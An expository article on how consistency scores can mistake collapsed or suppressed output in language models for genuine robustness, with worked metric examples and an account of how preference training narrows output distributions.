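# Distinguishing Genuine Robustness from Reduced Output Diversity in Language Models

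## What counts as robustness, and what only looks like it

Robustness is a language model's ability to stay correct when the details of its input vary. Testers usually look for it by rephrasing questions and counting how often the answer stays the same, but a model can score well on this test without being robust. For example, a model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question gives the same answer however the question is reworded. If each question has four options and the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters, the model gets a quarter of the questions right, the same as blind guessing.

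Few working models are this crude, but training can push a model partway in that direction by concentrating its answers on a few responses or by making some responses very improbable. When tested with rephrased questions, such a model looks much like one that has mastered the subject. To tell the two apart, we first need some terms for how a model produces an answer.

### From probabilities to an answer

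A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, one token joins the text, and the process repeats. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole response:

P(response | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(w_T | prompt, w₁, …, w_{T−1})

The output distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all possible responses to one prompt. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that the model supplies this distribution but does not identify a "best" response, so choosing one is a separate decision. He also warns against reading "probable" as "correct", because a model fitted to a body of text gives high probability to what is typical of that text, and the fitting procedure does not check whether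 the text is true.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so a prompt yields one fixed response. Sampling draws the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token is probable. Sampling temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. This changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their order. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2.

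A tester can therefore manufacture consistency without touching the model. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three letters 0.2. Under greedy decoding it answers "B" every time, while under sampling at a temperature of 1 it answers "B" two times in five. Repeating a greedy run reveals nothing about how widely the distribution spreads. (In practice, even greedy answers from a hosted model vary a little. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from an AI company, traces this mainly to server load: the number of requests that a server processes together affects the order in which it adds up rounded numbers, and the small differences sometimes change the result.)

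### Accuracy, consistency and capability

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Consistency is how often it gives the same answer across rephrasings or repeated samples, whether or not the answer is right. *LUMOS* (2026) measures consistency by repetition. It collects one greedy answer and ten sampled answers per question, then calculates the share of the eleven that match the most frequent answer, explicitly without regard to correctness. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) varies the wording instead. It gives a model each multiple-choice question in its original form and in five paraphrases, then counts how many different answers the model gives.

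The tester has to compare longer answers by meaning, because two responses can differ in nearly every word and still agree, and sampling rarely repeats a long answer exactly. For example, if the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at each of fifty steps, sampling picks it all fifty times in only about one run in two hundred.

If a model gives contradictory forecasts of the same event, at least one of them must be inaccurate. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses this to find faults even where nobody can yet check the forecasts themselves. Because it is hard to establish directly whether a model "knows" a fact, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats a correct answer that fails under a paraphrase as a practical sign of unstable knowledge. Neither argument implies that consistent answers are correct, since a model that never contradicts itself may be wrong in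 the same way each time.

Capability is a third quantity, and the easiest to confuse with the other two. It is what a model can produce with good prompting and enough attempts, as opposed to what it usually produces. Evaluators call the search for it elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without effective elicitation, a test can miss abilities that a model has but does not display under its default settings. One good answer to a hard problem is strong evidence that the ability exists, but a failed prompt is weaker evidence that it doesn't because, as Nordby (2025) observes in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, another prompt might have worked.

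Capability therefore depends on how much effort goes into eliciting it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the level as what a motivated bad actor could get out of a model with further training, better prompts or more computation, and notes that there is no clear point at which to stop looking. Extra attempts reveal capability only where a lucky guess is unlikely. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and on a four-option question a model that picks letters at random reaches 94% with ten attempts.

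### The two halves of genuine robustness

Researchers have no agreed definition of robustness, according to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025). The survey's formal definition describes a model whose output remains "stable or correct" when the input changes. A model that always answers "B" meets this definition because its output is stable, even when it is wrong. The survey's fuller working definition adds accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness. Draft testing guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The always-"B" model meets this definition too, because its accuracy on four-option questions stays at 25%.

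Genuine robustness needs a stricter definition, one that requires a model to stay correct when irrelevant features of the input change and to change its answer when relevant ones do. If a nurse asks a model for the dose of a drug, the patient's surname should not affect the answer, but the patient's weight usually should. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) makes the same distinction for programming problems. A model should handle typing errors and stray words, but it must write a different program when one word in the task changes from "max" to "min".

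Many tests check only whether a model's answer stays the same when the question's meaning does. *LANTERN* (2026), for example, defines a robust model as one that keeps choosing the correct option despite rephrasing, noise and adversarial edits, assuming the meaning is unchanged. This is a reasonable goal, but because every version of a question has the same correct answer, the test can't show whether the model changes its answer when it should. A model that ignored the question and always gave the same answer could therefore get a perfect consistency score.

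Scoring the rephrased questions for accuracy as well would catch the model that always answers "B". It would miss a model that has memorised the answer to a well-known puzzle and repeats it whenever the puzzle's familiar words appear. That model answers every paraphrase correctly and fails only when someone changes a number in the puzzle, because it still gives the old answer. To detect this, testers need pairs of questions whose right answers differ. *SCORE* (2026), a method for assessing systems that answer questions about natural hazards from retrieved documents, checks both that paraphrasing a question preserves the answer's meaning and that changing the location or type of hazard alters it.

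The second half cannot stand alone either, because a model whose output changes with every comma would pass it. It is also not always obvious which features are relevant. In one of their edits, which they treat as a grey area, Ismailov and Asanova replace an ordinary noun such as "characters" with an obscure technical term. A tester who writes such pairs must first decide what a competent person would do with each one.

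### Four causes of the same score

Suppose a tester asks a model for the capital of Australia in twenty phrasings and gets the same response each time. At least four explanations are possible, and they imply very different things about what the model can do.

In the best case, the model answers correctly under every wording because it has learnt the fact and recognises the question. It answers "Canberra" however it is asked for Australia's capital, and "Wellington" when the question changes to New Zealand's. Its output distribution is narrow, as it should be for a question with one answer, and in this case its usual output is a fair indication of its capability.

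Another possibility is that the outputs have collapsed onto one answer. In mode collapse, the output distribution concentrates on a few responses where many would be valid, as when a model suggests the same two names for a café however often someone asks. The always-"B" model is the extreme case, because it gives its favoured response even where that response is wrong. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that the value of varied output depends on the task, and convergence that would be welcome in answers about capital cities is a failure in brainstorming. The score doesn't show whether collapse has reduced the model's capability. A different prompt or a higher temperature may still bring out the alternatives, or they may have become so improbable that no practical number of attempts would produce them, in which case the model can do less than before.

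The twenty identical responses might also be refusals. Output suppression makes certain responses improbable without removing the knowledge or skill that produces them. Developers do this deliberately when they train a model to refuse requests such as instructions for making a poison, and the training can also make the model refuse harmless questions. The observed answers then understate the model's capability, because another prompt, many more attempts or further training may recover the suppressed responses. Suppression and collapse overlap, since making some responses less probable makes others more probable. The terms differ in emphasis, with collapse describing where the probability has gone and suppression being a claim that the responses that lost it are still recoverable.

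Lastly, the model may have learnt the same error under every phrasing and answer "Sydney" each time. Better prompting is then unlikely to help, because the model may have no correct answer to elicit. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), which compares a model's answers across languages, argues that matching wrong answers are better evidence of one shared representation than matching right answers. A model could have learnt the right answer separately in each language, but learning the same wrong answer separately would require the same mistake in both sets of training text. The argument is weaker for popular misconceptions, which appear in many languages. Still, a consistently wrong model can be more coherent than an inconsistent one that is right more often.

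A consistency score alone cannot distinguish these explanations. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) defines one such score as the probability that two paraphrases of a problem are either both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, so a model that gets every problem wrong receives the maximum score. Measuring accuracy as well helps somewhat. High consistency with low accuracy rules out genuine robustness and leaves the other three explanations, but high accuracy does not by itself show that the model would respond to a change that matters. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) describes measurements that look normal while the system is failing, and distinguishes faults that no available signal could reveal from faults that nobody has installed the right check for. Apparent stability, meaning high consistency that does not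 come from genuine robustness, is often the second kind, and the missing check may be as simple as a question with a different correct answer.

### Stages of training, and two kinds of collapse

Models acquire these habits at different stages of training. Pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability to the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good answers to chosen prompts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards responses that a model of human preferences scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums, or code that has to pass tests. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and much of the narrowing of a model's answers happens there.

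Mode collapse is easy to mistake for "model collapse", which is the degradation caused by training on machine-generated data. Text written by a model contains fewer rare facts and unusual phrasings than human writing, and a model trained on that text produces even fewer. Over several generations, the rare material can disappear and errors can build up. Mode collapse can occur in a single model trained only on human writing, and the missing variety may still be recoverable from that model, whereas a model trained after many generations of machine-written text may never have been exposed to the rare material.

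### Why a buyer or certifier needs to know

Someone choosing a model needs to know what caused a high score before deciding what to do next. A collapsed model might sort invoices well, but a company that wants help with product ideas should avoid it. A learned error calls for corrected data or a reference document in the prompt, and rewording the question probably won't help. The Princeton researchers note in their comment to NIST that, of two equally accurate systems, one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to guard against than one that fails on different tasks each run. But someone has to identify those tasks first, and agreement between answers doesn't show which ones they are.

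The stakes are higher for a certifier. The same researchers observe that aircraft systems must demonstrate reliability before they enter service, and they want similar thresholds to inform AI deployment. The model that always answers "B" would pass a threshold based on a consistency score. Suppression creates a separate danger when a certifier is testing whether a model can help with something harmful. If the model refuses twenty times out of twenty, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have knowledge that an outsider can unlock with a few hours of further training. A certifier who assumes the model lacks the knowledge may approve it without the safeguards it needs.

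## How consistency scores treat a model that always gives the same answer

Most of the scores that testers use for rephrased questions give full marks to a model that always answers "B". For each of these scores, the tester asks every question in k phrasings and compares the k answers, which are all the same for this model.

### The formulas in use

The simplest score is the share of phrasings that match the majority answer. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define it for a single question as

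majority share = (number of phrasings that produce the most common answer) / k

and average it over all the questions. They use greedy decoding for every phrasing, so that random sampling does not add disagreement of its own. If five phrasings produce B, B, B, B and C, the majority share is 0.8. The idea is older than language models. *POSIX* (2024) notes that earlier work on prompt sensitivity borrowed the variation ratio, a statistic from 1965, which is one minus the majority share.

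Pairwise agreement counts matching pairs instead. NVIDIA's *SCORE* (2025), which shares only its name with the natural-hazards method mentioned earlier, calls it the consistency rate:

pairwise agreement = (number of pairs of phrasings with the same answer) / (k(k − 1)/2)

Five phrasings make ten pairs. If the answers are B, B, B, B and C, six of the ten pairs match, so the pairwise agreement score is 0.6. Pairwise agreement also depends on how the minority answers are distributed. The majority share is 0.6 both for B, B, B, C, C and for B, B, B, C, D, but the pairwise scores are 0.4 and 0.3.

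Other scores are based on whether the answers are right. One is the spread, which is the model's accuracy under its best phrasing minus its accuracy under its worst. *SCORE* tried ten prompts on nine models and found spreads of 1.3 to 15.2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each. These figures exclude one prompt that demanded a single-letter reply and sharply lowered every model's accuracy. *SCORE* also notes that a narrow spread does not prove stability, because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another without affecting its accuracy.

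A narrow spread can even hide changes between right and wrong, if a phrasing that fails on one question succeeds on the next. For this reason Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, measures variation within each question. Give each answer a score s of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the share of phrasings answered correctly. The variance for one question is then

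v = ((s₁ − p)² + (s₂ − p)² + … + (s_k − p)²) / k

Sadrieh also compares the spread for a whole dataset with the average gap between the best and worst phrasing of each question. Across eleven datasets and four base models, the dataset-level spread was on average 54% smaller than the per-question gap, because the best and worst phrasings varied from question to question.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a pair of measures for classification tasks, in which a model assigns each text to one of C classes. Sensitivity describes how widely the answers to one text scatter across phrasings:

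sensitivity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_C ln p_C) / ln C

Here p₁ is the average probability of class 1 across the phrasings, or the share of phrasings that produce class 1 if each gives one fixed answer. Sensitivity is 0 when every phrasing yields the same class and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over all classes. Their second measure, which they call consistency, compares two texts from the same class. It equals 1 − ½(|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_C − q_C|), where p and q are the two texts' answer shares. It is therefore high when the model treats texts from the same class alike, which differs from the meaning of "consistency" elsewhere in these sections.

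### Why constant failure counts as stability

When every answer is simply right or wrong, the variance has a short form. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the average of the squared scores is p, the same as the average of the scores. Variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which gives

v = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance, p(1 − p), is zero both when the model is right under every phrasing (p = 1) and when it is wrong under every phrasing (p = 0). It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and is symmetric around that point, so a question answered correctly under one of five phrasings has the same variance, 0.16, as a question answered correctly under four of five.

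A weak model can therefore look more stable than a moderately accurate one. Suppose further training takes a model from always failing a set of questions to answering them correctly in half of their phrasings. The model has improved, but its variance has gone from the best possible value to the worst. Partial credit doesn't remove the problem. If scores range from 0 to 1 and average p, their variance can't exceed p(1 − p), so it still approaches zero as p does.

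The variance of correctness also does not reflect changes from one wrong answer to another. If the right answer is B and a model replies A, C, D, A and C, the variance is zero because every reply is wrong. The majority share is 0.4, which does reflect the inconsistency, but it does not depend on correctness, so five identical wrong answers get a perfect score.

### Two models and one hundred questions

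A hypothetical test has 100 four-option questions, each phrased five ways, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters. Model 1 answers four of the five phrasings of every question correctly. Its errors are spread equally over the five phrasings, and in each one it picks the letter after the correct one (B when the answer is A, and so on, with A when the answer is D). Model 2 always answers "B". The table also includes a model that never makes a mistake.

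| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 25% | 100% |
| Majority share | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread between best and worst phrasing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of correctness | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency within a class (Errica and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model 2 differs from the perfect model only in the accuracy row. The spread fails in another way, since it is zero for Model 1, which changes its answer to every question. If all of Model 1's wrong answers had been on the same phrasing, the spread would have been 100 points.

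Errica and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always predicts one class has a sensitivity near 0 and a consistency near 1, and they offer both measures as complements to accuracy. But they also suggest choosing models with low sensitivity and high consistency for production software, and Model 2 fits that description. Their consistency measure can't distinguish Model 2 from the perfect model because it only compares texts from the same class. If a tester compared questions with different right answers, the perfect model would score 0, while Model 2 would still score 1.

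No working model in these studies is as bad as Model 2, but there are milder cases. In Errica and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 sorted Web of Science papers into seven classes under thirty rephrasings of the instructions. Its sensitivity was only 0.043, so rewording hardly changed its answers, but its F1 score (in effect its accuracy here) was 0.63. In this case the within-class consistency of 0.48 was a warning sign, because the model's errors were stable but spread over more than one class.

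*SCORE* found a similar pattern when it repeated questions with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7. Qwen2 7B, the smallest model tested, had low accuracy, yet its answers matched in 92.5% of pairs on MMLU-Pro, compared with 83.3% for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone choosing between the two by agreement alone would have picked the weaker model. The test kept the wording fixed, and the result doesn't establish whether Qwen2 7B favoured particular answer letters.

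Flouro and Chadwick, who work for a company that develops model compression, compare a small Qwen3 model before and after compression. Asked for the largest planet in ten phrasings, the original model named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, for a majority share of 0.2. After compression had removed about a third of its parameters, six of the ten answers were that the largest planet is the sun, and the share rose to 0.6. They conclude that nobody should optimise this score without checking accuracy. This example covers only one question, though, and the rise was not general even in their own data. Over fifty prompts testing factual recall, the average majority share fell from 0.44 to 0.23 after compression.

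Agreement is useful as a tie-breaker because a model with high agreement makes predictable mistakes, but *SCORE* recommends using it this way only for models of similar accuracy. Models 1 and 2 differ in accuracy by 55 points.

### Leaving out the questions a model never solves

Sadrieh recognises that questions with p = 0 make a model appear more stable than it is, and proposes conditional local variance to correct for this. This measure averages v over only the solvable questions, which are those the model answers correctly under at least one phrasing.

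Conditional local variance works well against the fault it targets. A hypothetical Model 3 fails half of its questions under every phrasing and answers the other half correctly four times in five. Its ordinary variance is 0.08, half that of Model 1, although it is no steadier on the questions it can solve and much worse overall. Conditional local variance excludes the questions Model 3 always fails, so it gives both models 0.16.

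The repair doesn't work for Model 2, because it removes the questions on which constant answering fails and keeps only those it gets right by luck. The 25 remaining questions are the ones whose correct answer happens to be "B". Model 2 solves them under all five phrasings, so p = 1 for each question and the conditional variance is zero.

As with pass@k, lucky guesses count. A model that guesses afresh for each phrasing gets at least one of five right on about 76 questions in 100. For written answers, the tester must also choose a threshold. Sadrieh scores each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference text and counts a question as solvable if at least one of its phrasings reaches 0.375. Raising the threshold removed questions with low but steady scores, which increased the conditional variance for every training method in the thesis but did not change which methods ranked best.

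A tester who uses the measure can at least report the size of the solvable set with it, since "zero variance on 25 of 100 questions" is a very different claim from "zero variance".

### Correcting for chance

Two phrasings can agree simply because a model uses one letter a great deal. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. It was designed for two people labelling the same items, and here each phrasing takes the place of a person:

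κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum, over all the letters, of each letter's share of the answers under one phrasing times its share under the other. Model 1 uses all four letters equally, so its chance agreement is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. Its answers match on 60 of the 100 questions for any two phrasings, so its kappa is (0.6 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.47, compared with 1 for a perfect model.

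For Model 2, the observed agreement is 1. The chance agreement is also 1, because two sources that only produce "B" always match. Kappa is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. This is more useful than a perfect score because the tester can see from it that the answers never vary, so they can't be used to distinguish real agreement from a habit of answering "B". A program that silently replaces the undefined value with 1 would remove this warning.

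Kappa is unreliable when a model almost always gives the same answer. Suppose a model answers "B" to all 100 questions in one phrasing, and "B" to 99 and "C" to one in another. Observed and chance agreement are both 0.99, so kappa is 0. If the model instead answers "C" to that same question in both phrasings, kappa is 1. Changing one answer moves the score from chance level to perfect, so a tester should check how often each letter occurs before interpreting the result.

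This safeguard works only if the tester calculates kappa on the letters the model chose. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked human annotators to mark models' answers under twelve prompt templates. They then calculated Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two sets of labels, on the marks (right or wrong) and obtained 0.81 over six datasets combined. When kappa is calculated on marks, Model 2 no longer causes an error. It is right on the same 25 questions and wrong on the same 75 every time, so its kappa is exactly 1. Model 1's is −0.25, because it never gets the same question wrong twice.

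Even then, kappa can be high for a model that is wrong in a varied but repeatable way. For example, a model that always chose the letter after the correct one would use all four letters equally and agree with itself perfectly, so it would receive a kappa of 1 with an accuracy of zero.

### Counting questions answered correctly every time

A tester can instead report the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every phrasing. A model then gets no credit for failing consistently, which removes the flaw in p(1 − p). *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports ordinary accuracy beside a strict figure that appears to be of this kind. GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B had similar accuracy on the original questions, at 79.2% and 80.7%, but scored 68.8% and 52.6% on the strict measure.

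Although the strict share gives no credit for consistent failure, it still ranks the two invented models awkwardly. Model 1 is right 80% of the time but fails one phrasing of every question, so its share is 0%. Model 2 ignores the questions and gets 25%.

Model 1 is an extreme case because its failures are spread as thinly as possible across the questions. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, the strict share would be about 33%, and if all the failures fell on the same 20 questions, it would be 80%. An accuracy of 80% over five phrasings can therefore occur with any strict share from 0% to 80%. Model 2's 25% is due to luck, but a model that made a new guess for each phrasing would get all five right on only about one question in a thousand, so the right baseline for the strict share depends on how the model guesses.

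Consistency scores also depend on the number of phrasings tested. If failures are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time answers all six phrasings correctly on 74% of questions, while one that is right 90% of the time does so on 53%. This compounding makes a five-point difference in accuracy look like a difference of about 20 points in reliability. *FormInv*, which tests models on reworded mathematical theorems, reports raw consistency from 50% to 82% across nine models and attributes most of that range to compounding over about six paraphrases. The observed rates were about nine points higher than independent failures would produce, because failures tended to cluster on the same theorems.

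The number of correctly answered phrasings for each question preserves more information than any of these summaries. Model 1 answered four phrasings correctly on all 100 questions, while Model 2 answered none correctly on 75 questions and all five on the other 25. These counts should be accompanied by a tally of the letters each model chose, which requires no answer key and would show 500 Bs for Model 2. A lopsided tally is only a reason for further checks, such as shuffling the options, because a good model would also produce one on a test whose correct answers were mostly "B".

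### When the marking is at fault

All of these formulas start from a recorded answer, but models often reply with a sentence, a refusal or something else that the marking program cannot read. Suppose five phrasings produce three Bs and two unreadable replies. If the program counts "unreadable" as an answer, the two unreadable replies match each other and pairwise agreement is 0.4. If it counts an unreadable reply as never matching anything, agreement is 0.3. If it discards unreadable replies, only the three Bs remain and agreement is 1.0.

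Errica and colleagues follow the first of these policies, assigning invalid replies to an extra class labelled "N/A". Under that rule, a model that never produces a valid label has a sensitivity of zero, the same as the perfect model. The rule is defensible because failing to give a usable answer is a kind of behaviour, but researchers then have to report the number of invalid replies next to the score.

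Reporting malformed replies separately from accuracy can distinguish failures that accuracy alone would not. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tracks both in models that classify images as worked examples are added to the prompt. Qwen2-VL-2B lost half its accuracy but produced no malformed replies, so it was choosing wrong labels. In two smaller models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M, malformed replies rose to between 90% and 98% as accuracy fell below chance.

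Rewording a question can itself make a model break the required answer format. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five compact models 150 queries, each in its original form and five variants, at a temperature of zero. (Their "output-mode collapse" is a change of reply format, from a bare label to conversational prose, and is unrelated to mode collapse.) When a task called for a label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in prose, which exact-match scoring misjudged. Only about 22% of these responses contained the correct label as a whole word. The other 78% or so, according to Liu and Meng, had left the set of permitted answers entirely. Because that figure covers all the remaining responses, it may include some that named a valid but wrong label.

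A whole-word search doesn't show how many of the prose replies were right in substance, because it misses answers like "the reviewer loved the film" when the expected label is "positive". Hua and colleagues tested how much apparent instability comes from such rigid marking, using seven models, six benchmarks and twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first marked the open models by comparing the probabilities assigned to the answer options. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the model wrote out its answer and another language model judged whether that answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

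They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are marked. The evidence for this is strong for average accuracy but weaker for individual questions. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to fifty ARC-Challenge questions and found that 86% of the questions got the same mark under all twelve templates. So about one question in seven still changed between right and wrong, while the model's overall accuracy barely moved. The 86% also includes any question that the model got wrong all twelve times.

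Scoring by option probabilities made Gemma 2 look erratic because some templates changed which option was most probable, but it can also make a model look more robust than it is. Sadrieh warns that this scoring requires only that the correct option stay slightly more probable than the others. The text the model would actually write may still change from phrasing to phrasing, so a model can pass as robust and prove brittle in use.

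Comparing written answers by meaning doesn't always require a judge model. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues measured similar stability with a program that recognises equivalent expressions. A judge model also needs to be checked against people, because one that accepts vague replies as correct would make an unstable model look steady. The judge used by Hua and colleagues agreed closely with human annotators overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, but the kappa was only 0.67 on questions about long stories. The annotators also found those answers hard to mark, and their agreement with one another was 0.69.

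## How training after pretraining narrows a model's answers

Pretrained (base) models tend to give varied answers to an open question, while the chat models built from them vary much less. A consistency score depends only on the model's answers, so it rises when post-training concentrates the output distribution, whether or not the model has learnt anything. We need to measure how much a model's answers vary to see when this happens.

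### Measuring the spread

When every response falls into one of a few categories, such as letters or digits, the spread depends only on their probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Entropy is the usual measure:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy H rises as the answers spread out, as does the sensitivity score in the previous section, which is entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of answers, which is four when four answers are equally likely.

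A related quantity is the probability that two samples agree, which is the sum of the squared probabilities:

agreement = p₁² + p₂² + …

This is the value that pairwise agreement estimates when a tester repeats one prompt many times.

Longer responses need other measures, because no two are identical. Distinct n-grams are a count of the different runs of n words or tokens in a set of responses. Longer texts contain more of them by chance, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a version that divides the count U by the number expected if T n-grams came at random from a vocabulary of size V:

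adjusted distinct n-grams = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

This detects variety in wording, not in meaning.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. It is near 0 when the responses have nearly the same meaning and near 1 when they are unrelated. But embeddings also reflect topic and style, so two solutions to the same arithmetic problem can have similar embeddings even if one gives the answer as 12 and the other as 15.

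Testers can also count distinct meanings by grouping responses that express the same thing and counting the groups. The Vendi Score does this without hard boundaries between groups. To calculate it, testers divide the table of similarities between K responses by K, find the eigenvalues of the result, and raise e to the power of their entropy. The score is 1 for identical responses and K for completely unrelated ones. Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 have a score of about 1.4.

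### Why preference training concentrates the distribution

RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as, which is called the reference model. For a given prompt, write π(y) for the new model's probability of response y, π_ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the sum over all responses of π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This measures how far the two distributions differ, and β sets the penalty for differing.

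We can find the best distribution by rearranging this expression. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the total of the results. Dividing by Z then gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this substitution, the objective becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is largest when the KL term is smallest. That term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. The optimum is therefore π*, so each response's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(reward/β).

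When β is small, small differences in reward cause large changes in the relative probability of responses. If β is 0.1 and two responses start out equally probable, a reward advantage of 0.3 makes one about twenty times as probable as the other. If their rewards are equal, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. In theory, then, preference training should preserve the variety among equally good answers.

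Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this fails in practice because human raters favour familiar text. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + noise

The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

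If α is positive, the reference probability is now raised to a power above 1. Among responses of equal true quality, those that were already common become more likely at the expense of the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and the true-quality term is the same for all three. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

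| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if A is correct | 50% | 78% |
| Accuracy if B is correct | 30% | 17% |
| Accuracy if C is correct | 20% | 5% |
| Agreement between two samples | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Effective number of answers | 2.8 | 1.9 |

If B is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 17% while agreement rises from 0.38 to 0.64. If A is correct, the same change in the distribution is a clear improvement. Agreement is the same in both cases, so a tester who looks only at agreement can't tell whether the training helped.

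The model can also still produce the correct answer, B. Ten samples include B at least once 97% of the time before the sharpening and 84% of the time after it. The model is much less likely to answer correctly on any one attempt, but it has lost rather little of its capability.

A tester who always takes the most probable answer would see no change, since A stays on top. Sharpening also doesn't always increase agreement between phrasings of a question. Suppose a second phrasing swaps the probabilities of A and B. Two samples, one from each phrasing, match 34% of the time before sharpening and only 27% after it, because each phrasing now puts more probability on a different answer. A narrower distribution raises agreement across phrasings when they share the same most probable answer.

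### How strong is the bias towards familiar text?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the response rated more helpful was also more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a margin of 0.07.

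This is good evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how much sharpening a real training run produces. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, and the power also depends on the developer's choice of β. Some of the measured "bias" could also be a reasonable preference for clear writing, since the pairs were matched on correctness but not on clarity, and predictable text may often be easier to follow.

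Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias, because a reward model that learnt the raters' preferences perfectly would learn the bias too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point in its review of earlier work. A reward model also scores one response at a time, so it can't penalise a model for telling every user the same joke.

A model trained this way may not acquire much of the raters' taste. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they judged other texts. A model that rarely produces an unusual answer may therefore still rate one fairly.

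### Recovering variety with a different prompt

If training has only made the alternatives less probable, a different prompt might still produce them. In Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses and a probability for each. In a variant, they request only responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a collapsed model still gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but when the prompt requests a distribution of jokes, the most typical response contains several.

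On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. When asked directly to name a US state, models repeatedly answered California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, its average probabilities closely matched the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

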